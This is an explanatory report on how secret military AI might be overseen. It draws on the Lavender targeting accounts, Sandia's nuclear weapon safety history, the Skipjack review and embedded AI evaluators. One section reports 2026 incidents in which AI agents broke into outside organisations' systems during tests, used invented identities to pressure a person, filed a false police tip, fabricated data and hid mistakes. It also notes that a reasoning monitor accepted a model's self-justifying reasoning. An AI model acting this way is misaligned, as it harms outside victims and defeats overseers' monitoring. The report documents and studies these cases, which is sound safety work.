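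In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that analysts must check independently that each target meets the requirements of international law. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army denied using AI to identify terrorists but did not deny that Lavender existed.

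These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described what analysts were supposed to do and the officers described what they remembered doing. A database that ranks people becomes a target list if tired analysts approve whoever is at the top, regardless of what the rules require. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that analysts might do this because people tend to trust a machine's output and commanders wanted large numbers of targets quickly.

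Later in April 2024, The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 university talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find new militants during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. The colonel said that people still made the decisions. The talk is good evidence that the army had such a tool, and it is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. It doesn't confirm the 37,000 names, the 90% or the 20 seconds, and nothing published since appears to settle those figures.

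Six sources are stronger evidence than one, but they may all have got the accuracy figure from the same briefing. The army could test the claim about review times by publishing how long each approval took. Without such records, readers have to rely on the judgement of reporters who know who the sources are. Leaks also depend on people willing to risk their careers or their freedom, and whistleblower law affects how many people will take that risk.

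### Traces of a classified AI system

A classified AI system leaves no debris, but it can still affect things outsiders can see.

| Trace | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Strike patterns | The pace of a campaign, and which sites it hit by mistake | Whether AI proposed the target, and who checked it |
| Procurement records | What a military unit wanted to buy | Whether the system arrived or works |
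| Court filings | Facts that a party states under oath or does not dispute | Anything that neither side needs for its case |
| Victims' reports | What harm occurred, where and when | What caused it inside the system |
| Supplier disclosures | How the supplier's models fail where it can watch them | What they do on classified networks |

Court filings have been the most informative source on American systems so far, partly by accident. In a dispute over xAI's power supply, the Pentagon swore that four AI models supported critical operations, and Anthropic's lawsuit showed how little the company can see of Claude's classified use. But litigants choose facts that help them win, and these rarely include error rates.

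Strike patterns are harder to interpret than fallout. Strontium-90 in a tooth could only have come from fission, but a mistaken strike can happen without AI. Suppose investigators verify 300 strikes from a campaign and find that nine hit civilian buildings by mistake. To blame AI, they would need to know which of the 300 strikes relied on it and how often planners make the same mistake without it, and governments keep both facts secret. If seven of the nine buildings had once been military, the investigators could suspect an outdated database, but they couldn't tell whether a language model had made the problem worse.

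Many failures would leave no evidence for outsiders to find. Nobody outside the invented intelligence agency could notice the reports that its model ranked too low. A false summary might lead a commander to reject a good plan, and the public would see only that nothing happened. If a model wrongly flags a traveller as a threat, the traveller may never learn why officials stopped them. Near misses also go unseen, because catching an error prevents the harm that might have exposed it. Researchers can look for such failures only indirectly, for example by running simulated crises on public models.

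### How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In several incidents at AI developers and a government institute, AI agents acted on other people's real systems in ways the agents' operators had not intended, mostly during tests of hacking ability. None of the incidents involved a classified system, but they give an idea of how often such failures go unnoticed.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
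|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |
| Agents tested by a British institute targeted real people and software | 25–28 July | The institute's security staff saw unusual traffic on 28 July |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic searched its records and found all three on 24 July |
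| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems | January | Anthropic found it in August |
| Claude sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic told the police on 7 October |

The first discovery began when Hugging Face, an affected outsider that hosts AI models and data, found an intruder in its systems. The company published an account within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face could describe the harm in detail but could not name the model or its owner, and only the operator could explain what had happened. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

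OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find the problem itself. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that its incident-response leaders had not understood what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Someone who put these observations together could have recognised the danger, but need-to-know rules would make that harder in a classified programme.

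OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three break-ins within a day (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the worst, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Two of the victims, the only ones Anthropic had reached when it published the account, had noticed nothing, so the incidents might never have come out without the search.

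Even that careful search, with full access to the records, missed one of the four known break-ins. In August, while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a set of overlooked transcripts that included the January break-in. Anthropic reported in September that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

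Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, which matched their written reasoning. When researchers reran parts of the record with stronger evidence that the internet was real, one model, Claude Mythos 5, often attacked anyway. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing the task. It also found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted that reasoning. An auditor who sees only a model's explanations could make the same mistake.

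Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, caught its incident faster. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, but the alert came from general network monitoring, up to three days after the activity began.

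Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a government body through a Philadelphia website about unsolved murders, and a filter marked it as spam. Police learned of the tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Other cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the effects as minimal but withholds the names of the organisations, so outside researchers cannot ask those organisations whether the rating is accurate.

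Some misbehaviour affects no outsider. In September OpenAI published six reports of cases from training and testing in which models had, among other things, fabricated data and tried to conceal mistakes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Only someone with access to the internal records could have found these cases. A model that made up part of an intelligence summary would be equally hard to detect from outside.

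An air-gapped network would have prevented most of these incidents by keeping the agents off the internet. But it would also remove the outsiders who might notice a problem and report it publicly. Within five days of Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI made its own, which led to Anthropic's search and, through the work with METR, to the discovery of the fourth break-in. On a classified network, the victim might be another office, whose staff could report the problem only to people with the right clearance.

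Anthropic was able to search 481 million transcripts because it had kept them, but it cannot search the records of Claude's classified work, which it cannot see. An agency could run a similar search with Anthropic's published methods if it saved its models' transcripts and gave someone the time and authority to read them.

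## How nuclear weapons were made safer in secret

People inside a secret programme can find faults that outsiders cannot see, but may still struggle to get them fixed. The best-documented example is the American nuclear stockpile. By 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, had worked out how to keep an accident from setting off a nuclear explosion. In 1990, nearly half of the weapons still lacked the engineers' safety system.

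### What an accident can do to a bomb

A modern nuclear weapon contains a "pit" of plutonium surrounded by ordinary high explosive. Detonators set off the explosive in a precise pattern, which squeezes the pit evenly and starts a chain reaction. An accident can set off the explosive unevenly and scatter radioactive plutonium. A much worse accident can feed power into the firing system, so that the weapon explodes as designed.

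Early bombs avoided this danger because crews carried the nuclear material separately and inserted it on the way to the target. That took too long once American planners feared a surprise attack, so designers built weapons that were always ready. Between 1950 and 1980, American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents, according to Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*. None caused a nuclear explosion, but three of them did much to change how engineers thought about safety:

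- Goldsboro, North Carolina, January 1961. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute, as it would in an attack, and the other broke apart on the ground. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who later reviewed the stockpile for Congress, wrote that a single switch, by staying off, had prevented a full nuclear explosion.
- Palomares, Spain, January 1966. A B-52 collided with the tanker aircraft refuelling it. The high explosive in two of its four bombs detonated on impact and spread plutonium over the area. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to the United States.
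- Thule, Greenland, January 1968. A B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near an American base. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated and contaminated the ice. The Air Force then stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the Goldsboro bombs safer in the crash, but the Air Force had not yet installed it, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). Stevens, who led weapon safety work at Sandia, could not say more in the unclassified version of his history because a 1997 rule classified any detail beyond the government's published account.

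These accidents exposed weaknesses in how engineers had thought about safety. A fall from a damaged aircraft can operate the same sensors and timers as a deliberate release. Most of the older safety switches had motors that ran on the aircraft's own 28-volt supply, so a damaged cable might turn a switch on. Designers had also assumed that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuits, and they built elaborate computer models of accidents on such assumptions. Plummer and Greenwood, who worked at Sandia, write that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Melted solder can flow back and reconnect a circuit, and a charred circuit board can start to conduct electricity.

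### The Walske criteria

In March and April 1968, Carl Walske, chair of the committee that linked the Defense Department with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on these risks. He had begun discussing limits with Sandia in 1967, so the Thule crash was not the original reason for them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints the criteria.

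"One-point safety" means that if a weapon's explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion more powerful than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The design of the nuclear parts must achieve this without relying on a separate safety device.

Walske's definition was stricter than an earlier way of calculating the risk. In one case, designers had estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion if the detonation began at a particular spot. They could multiply that by a 1 in 1,000 chance that an accident would start the detonation there, to get one in a million. Under Walske's definition, a weapon had to meet the limit even if the detonation began at the worst possible spot.

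| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion | What it implies for a stockpile of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion per weapon over its lifetime | 1 in 100,000 that any of them ever explodes |
| A fire, crash or other accident | 1 in a million for each weapon exposed | 1 in 10,000 if accidents expose 100 weapons; 1 in 100 if they expose all 10,000 |
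| High explosive detonates at one point | 1 in a million for each weapon affected | 6 in a million if it happens to six weapons, the number at Palomares and Thule together |

Before 1968, a typical requirement set the limit at one in a million without saying whether that applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. Walske pointed out that if it applied to each weapon, 10,000 weapons would together carry a risk of about one in a hundred. He and Sandia's engineers considered that risk politically unacceptable, so they tightened the limit for normal conditions to one in a billion.

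The total risk of an accidental nuclear explosion depends partly on how many weapons the military exposes to accidents, so keeping armed bombers on the ground reduces the risk, as does better design. The quality of each weapon matters even more. If accidents expose 100 weapons and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding, the chance that at least one explodes is nearly 1 in 10.

The criteria applied only to future designs, so the military could keep the thousands of weapons it already had. Experiments also could not prove that a weapon met the criteria, because nobody can stage every kind of accident. Sandia therefore needed a design simple enough for engineers to understand how it would fail.

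### Strong links and weak links

The system that Sandia devised works like this:

1. A barrier surrounds the parts that fire the detonators. It keeps out stray electricity, whether from lightning, a damaged cable or the aircraft's own power supply.
2. Energy can pass through the barrier only by way of two strong links, which are rugged mechanical switches that normally block it.
3. Each strong link lets energy through only after it receives the right coded sequence, often of 24 steps. In most designs, one wrong step locks it. One link's sequence comes from a person's deliberate command, and the other's from sensors that detect the motion of a real delivery, such as a bomb's spin.
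4. The weapon also needs a weak link to fire, often a capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. The capacitor contains materials that melt at a fairly low temperature, so a fire should disable the weapon before it can destroy the barrier or the strong links.

If each of the 24 steps has two possible values, a random signal would match the right sequence about once in 16.8 million tries. Signals from a damaged circuit are not truly random, so engineers also check that the sequence does not resemble anything an accident is likely to produce.

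Sandia's tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail to protect the weapon in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. Two independent links therefore meet the one-in-a-million limit. But if 5% of the accidents that defeat one link also defeated the other, the combined risk would be 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the limit. Designers therefore try to use a different mechanism for each link.

In the first version, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could damage a link while the capacitor still worked. The cables to the detonators also had to leave the protected region, and an accident might send power directly into them. The Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear warheads, addressed this by adding another strong link at the detonator. Strong links are still in use, and Sandia Lab News (2013) reported that a factory had built its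 1,000th for a refurbished submarine warhead.

Engineers also recommended a less sensitive explosive, to stop accidents from scattering plutonium. An impact at about 100 miles per hour can detonate conventional explosive, while the insensitive kind takes at least 1,200. But the insensitive kind has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive for the Navy's new Trident missile. With the safer explosive, the missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, use less powerful ones, or lose about a tenth of its range.

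### Robert Peurifoy's campaign

Sandia's managers held back an early warning. In the 1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer there, wrote an internal memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He pointed out that far more people worked on making weapons reliable than on making them safe. Managers recalled the memo and kept one copy on file. When Brumleve wrote a fuller report, his department manager, Robert Peurifoy, declined to approve its publication. But a vice-president passed it to selected reviewers and, in February 1968, called a management review of nuclear safety, which Stevens believes was Sandia's first.

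Peurifoy later became the leading advocate for safer weapons. In September 1973 he took charge of weapon development at Sandia, read the accident reports and concluded that the weapons carried by aircraft needed urgent attention. He required the new safety system in all new designs and proposed adding it to older bombs. Some of Sandia's leaders objected that changing the older bombs would make their earlier work look imperfect, and that new weapons would replace those bombs anyway.

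In November 1974, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning on record in a letter to the general who oversaw weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces the letter. Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four more by 1985. He wrote that until then, the military should keep them on alert only where national security absolutely required it. Officials responded by ordering detailed studies of each weapon, which Stevens describes as mostly a way to delay.

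Peurifoy's colleague Stan Spray tried to persuade people with physical evidence. He burned and crushed weapon parts in tests, then showed visitors the charred circuit boards and explained what current might still flow through them. About 5,000 people had seen these briefings by 1990, but many of them worked at Sandia. By mid-1985, only about 800 people from elsewhere had attended.

The new system entered the stockpile in 1977 in the B61-5 bomb. Some of the aircraft in Europe meant to carry it were too old to send the coded signal in flight. Stevens wanted ground crews to send the signal as late as possible, but the Air Force chose to bypass the strong link when it loaded the bombs onto them. The bombs then stood on alert without one of the two protections Sandia had designed.

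The armed services had reasons to resist. They needed weapons that would work at short notice, refitting old weapons competed for money with building new ones, and many officers resented civilian control over the stockpile. They could also point out that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but that record was weak evidence of safety. It included Goldsboro and an accident in North Dakota in September 1980, when a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them.

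### The senator, the newspapers and the Drell panel

By the late 1980s, Peurifoy worried most about SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. In February 1988 he asked the Energy Department, which had taken over the weapons programme, to arrange a briefing for senior officials, but nobody replied. A government-commissioned review that July warned that attention to safety had waned. Sandia's president then softened a draft letter of concern, addressed it to a less senior official than originally planned, and got no answer.

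The campaign advanced partly by chance. In April 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia while campaigning for a New Mexico colleague, heard Peurifoy's briefing and offered to raise the matter with the energy secretary. Soon afterwards Gordon Moe, who had led the 1988 review, was preparing to brief the energy and defence secretaries and wanted Peurifoy there. One of Peurifoy's superiors refused to approve the travel money, and Sandia's president wanted him at a staff meeting that day, but they eventually let him attend the secretaries' briefing.

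Officials set up a new safety committee that autumn, but the missiles stayed on alert. In spring 1990 The Washington Post published articles on the problem, and Peurifoy was an important source. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert in June, more than 15 years after Fowler's letter.

The panel that Drell chaired for the House Armed Services Committee also included John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. It reported in December, too late to have caused Cheney's decision, but it made the wider problem public and confirmed that Peurifoy's group had been right. According to the committee's report, 52% of weapons had the new safety system, and there was no technical reason to delay equipping the rest.

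The panel also described a newer problem. For about three years, faster computers had let designers simulate explosions in three dimensions instead of two. The results showed that an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely for some warheads than anyone had believed. The military had already begun to modify some nuclear artillery shells.

Some of what the panel wanted happened quickly, but mainly because the Cold War was ending. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all bombers off alert and withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment by critics of the weapons programme, found that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the military had retired older weapons. But Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest remaining weapons still lacked the new kind of strong link. The Navy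 also kept the conventional explosive in its Trident warheads.

### Rival laboratories and JASON

Two competing laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear parts of American weapons. Each has the expertise to judge the other's designs and a reason to look for mistakes. The Drell panel wanted to keep both laboratories and have each lead a "red team" to look for dangers in the other's weapons. The red team would exclude anyone from the team that had developed the weapon, and it could take unresolved disagreements with the designers to the defence and energy secretaries.

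Such reviews can cause resentment. In 1967 Livermore planned to make an explosive device less safe before lowering it into a New Mexico gas well. Bob Reed of Sandia objected, and the organisers postponed the test to change the procedure. Livermore's test director then asked Sandia to take Reed off safety reviews, but Sandia refused. Sandia's current safety assessors have their own funding and managers, according to Sandia slides. This makes it harder for a design team to punish them for criticism.

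Independent reviewers need detailed knowledge of the technology they review. In the early 1960s Sandia built a coded switch to stop anyone from arming a weapon without permission. The NSA spent about two weeks trying to work out the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, then found a way to work it out. Stevens concludes that knowing the technology well may matter more than being independent of the people who built it.

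In 2006 outside scientists checked a different claim, about how long plutonium pits last. Radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and the United States had stopped nuclear tests in 1992, so nobody could explode an old pit to see whether it still worked. Los Alamos and Livermore instead made samples age faster by adding an isotope that decays quickly.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who hold security clearances and advise the government, reviewed the laboratories' estimates and concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. Officials had previously assumed 45 to 60 years. The full review was secret, but JASON published a short summary that weakened the case for a large new pit factory. Peurifoy, by then retired, also rejected the idea that pits were "dying", in remarks quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019). In 2019 JASON was more cautious and urged the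 government to resume making pits while it studied ageing further.

### Why an available solution took so long

With the Walske criteria, Sandia's engineers had a target to design for, and Peurifoy could later name weapons that did not meet the government's own limits. Such a complaint was harder to dismiss than a general feeling that the weapons were unsafe. The engineers also had hardware that met the limits, so officials could not reply that nothing better existed.

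Nobody with a strong interest in safety had the power to withdraw a weapon from use. The military branch that used a weapon chaired the group that reviewed its safety, and most of the group's members reported to that branch. The Energy Department, which was supposed to balance the military's priorities, had only temporary appointees in its top weapons post for more than three years before October 1990. The Drell panel recommended that officials require proof that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

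Secrecy made the delay easier to sustain. People outside the programme knew that bombers had crashed, but they could not compare each weapon with the criteria or find out which ones lacked strong links. Peurifoy mostly worked within the secrecy rules, and later said he regretted not having been braver. His success depended on a senator with access to a cabinet secretary and on newspaper reports that officials had not authorised. By then it had also become much easier to give up old weapons, so his methods might have failed again if the Cold War had continued.

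### Could the same methods make military AI safer?

Part of the strong-link design carries over to AI systems that can act. An agency could put a physical barrier between a model and a weapon, and let an order through only after a person used a separate coded key that the model could not produce, however persuasive its output. Software could also cut off a model's tools whenever its monitor stopped working, much as a fire disables a weak link.

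A nuclear weapon should do nothing until someone deliberately fires it, so engineers can make it safer by blocking energy. That would not help with the invented intelligence agency's ranking model, which does harm by giving bad advice. The model has to keep producing answers, and a barrier cannot separate the good ones from the bad. Language models also take in both instructions and documents as text, so a hidden instruction in a report can look just like one from the user, whereas designers can choose a strong link's code so that nothing else resembles it.

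Combining safeguards is harder too. Two AI monitors that each miss 1 dangerous action in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million only if they failed independently. Models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, as with the monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning.

One advantage of AI is that testers can run a model millions of times without hurting anyone. About three million trials without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below one in a million. But the trials would have to resemble the real work, and someone would need to know the right answers. After a significant update, the old results might no longer apply. Strong links have protected weapons for decades, whereas the Pentagon's 2026 strategy called for new frontier models within 30 days of their release. Finishing three million trials in that time would mean running 100,000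 a day.

There is also no agreed AI equivalent of the Walske criteria, in NSPM-11 or elsewhere. A single limit for all military AI would mean little, because a missed intelligence report and a mistaken strike do very different harm, but an agency could still set limits for one task. For the ranking model, it might require that no more than 1 in 100 important reports fall outside the daily top 200, and that no office's important reports be missed much more often than average. An engineer who found the template fault could then show that the model had failed a requirement.

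The agency would also have to check that the repair reached every copy in use. Stevens knew of no procedure in the weapons programme for promptly checking that the services had installed a safety modification. The next routine review might reveal that a modification was missing, but usually only years later.

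## Outside experts allowed to inspect secret systems

A government that wants outsiders to trust a secret system can let a few of them examine it, as the United States did with the Drell panel and JASON. The value of such a review depends on who picks the reviewers, what they may see and publish, and whether anyone must respond to their findings.

### The Skipjack review

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority obtain the key. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Cryptographers remembered the unexplained design rules of DES and were unlikely to take another cipher on trust, so the administration invited five experts from outside the NSA to study Skipjack and report publicly.

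The five were well qualified. Walter Tuchman had led the IBM team that developed DES, and Ernest Brickell of Sandia had broken a strengthened version of Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme. The others were Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the research company BBN and David Maher of AT&T. But the government had chosen all five, and critics could object to some of their views or employers. Denning had already argued in print that police must be able to tap digital telephones, and AT&T planned to sell telephones containing the chip.

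The panel first met on 21 June and published its findings on 28 July. It could not repeat years of analysis in five weeks, so it examined how the NSA had designed and tested the Skipjack cipher, and ran some tests of its own. It found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut or, within the next 30 to 40 years, by trying every key. It also concluded that the cipher would stay strong if its design became public.

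The estimate for trying every key is easy to check. Skipjack's 80-bit key is 24 bits longer than the DES key, so a search takes 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as much work. The panel assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. At that rate, the cost would halve 24 times in 36 years, and searching for a Skipjack key would then cost as much as searching for a DES key did in 1993.

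Outsiders could not check the claim about shortcuts until June 1998, when the government declassified Skipjack so that companies could build it into software. Biham and Shamir, working with Alex Biryukov, soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds. They had noticed that one particular difference between two messages can never lead to another particular difference 24 rounds later. An attacker can therefore guess key bits in the other rounds and discard any guess that implies this impossible result, until only the right key is left. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and as late as 2009, cryptographers knew of no attack on all 32 rounds.

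The panel's judgement therefore held up, although readers could not tell from its public report how narrow the margin was. The Clipper system also had a fault in a part that the review did not cover.

Skipjack suited a short review because it was meant to do one thing, was small enough for five people to understand completely, and did not change after they left. A similar panel's verdict on the invented intelligence agency's ranking model would apply only until the agency fine-tuned the model again.

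### A safety board with a right to an answer

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a permanent reviewer in 1988, after years of safety problems at ageing nuclear weapons sites. The board oversees the Energy Department's plants and laboratories that make, maintain and dismantle the weapons. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board has about 100 staff, many of them engineers with security clearances, and some of these work full-time at the most important sites.

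The board cannot fine the department or close a plant. It relies on a procedure that the law sets out:

1. The board sends a draft recommendation to the energy secretary, who has 30 days to comment.
2. It then issues the final version and publishes everything in it that is not classified.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer.
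4. A secretary who accepts it must produce a plan for carrying it out, normally within 90 days. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.
5. If the board sees an imminent or severe danger, it also sends the recommendation to the president.

No such procedure applied to Glenn Fowler's 1974 letter about unsafe bombs, so officials could respond by ordering more studies. A department that accepts a recommendation may still act slowly. In 1994 the board warned that plutonium left in tanks and unsuitable containers when production stopped was becoming dangerous. The department agreed but fell behind its own schedule, and the board issued another recommendation on the problem in 2000. Because the documents were public, anyone could see which deadlines the department had missed.

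In May 2018, the department threatened the board's access by issuing Order 140.1. The order let officials withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made. It also excluded many facilities where an accident might kill workers but seemed unlikely to harm anyone outside the site. Officials kept the board's staff out of some discussions about handling weapons safely at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles them. The department said the order clarified roles. The board replied that the department had no legal power to limit it in this way, and held public hearings.

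Congress sided with the board in December 2019, after 19 months of dispute. It required the department to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the board considers necessary, and made clear that workers' safety was part of the board's job. The department rewrote its order in 2020.

An administration can also weaken the board by leaving its seats empty. Without a quorum of three members, the board cannot issue the formal recommendations that legally require a reply, although its staff can keep inspecting. In January 2025 it fell to two members, Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee, and Summers's term was due to end that October. In 2017 the board's own chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed abolishing it.

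### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies began to give outside assessors much greater access in 2026, though no law required them to. Six METR staff now work at Anthropic with company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

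METR had already started its first long assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took 11 weeks, from August to October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or three times would not have been surprising.

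Readers can check only part of this. One of METR's calculations, based on benchmark scores, gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, or 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

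A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The Skipjack report was similarly hard to verify until the government declassified the cipher. Anthropic has set no date for releasing its evidence.

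METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic has also answered some criticism, although it had no legal duty to. For a review of an earlier risk report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as that review anticipated. But if Anthropic had ignored the review, METR could only have complained in public.

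### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman promised that evaluators embedded at OpenAI would get the same access as employees. On 16 November the company named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), but their terms are narrower than Altman's promise.

In a six-week pilot that begins in December, Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this as "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

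That last restriction would keep the public from learning about any serious fault that Transluce found in an unreleased model. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access. Transluce can also tell readers which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the people who control them, and whether anyone could detect it. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*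 (2026). This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but also makes it harder to report undocumented problems that employees know about, such as a manager telling a team to ignore a warning.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

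OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable if attackers could use the finding. A delay is harder to justify if the finding is that the company broke its own rules, because the public then learns of the breach only when the company is ready.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewers | What they may see | What they may publish | Who must answer |
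|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack panel | The administration | The whole cipher and the NSA's tests | Conclusions, but not the secret design | Nobody |
| Nuclear safety board | The president and the Senate | Whatever the board considers necessary | Everything that is not classified | The energy secretary, by a deadline |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic picks METR | Much of what employees can see | Conclusions, and evidence that survives redaction | Nobody |
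| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI picks Transluce and approves its staff | Selected models, tests and records | Results on released models, after redaction | Nobody, but a board committee gets the full report |

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic to check it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments (*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*), although companies do give it access and free use of their models.

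Gyges is more convincing about power, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Scher gives a similar example from nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978. But bank regulators and the commission can enforce the rules their inspectors check. The nuclear safety board went to Congress to enforce a right, but METR could not do so if Anthropic withdrew its access.

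### Why none of this reaches classified work

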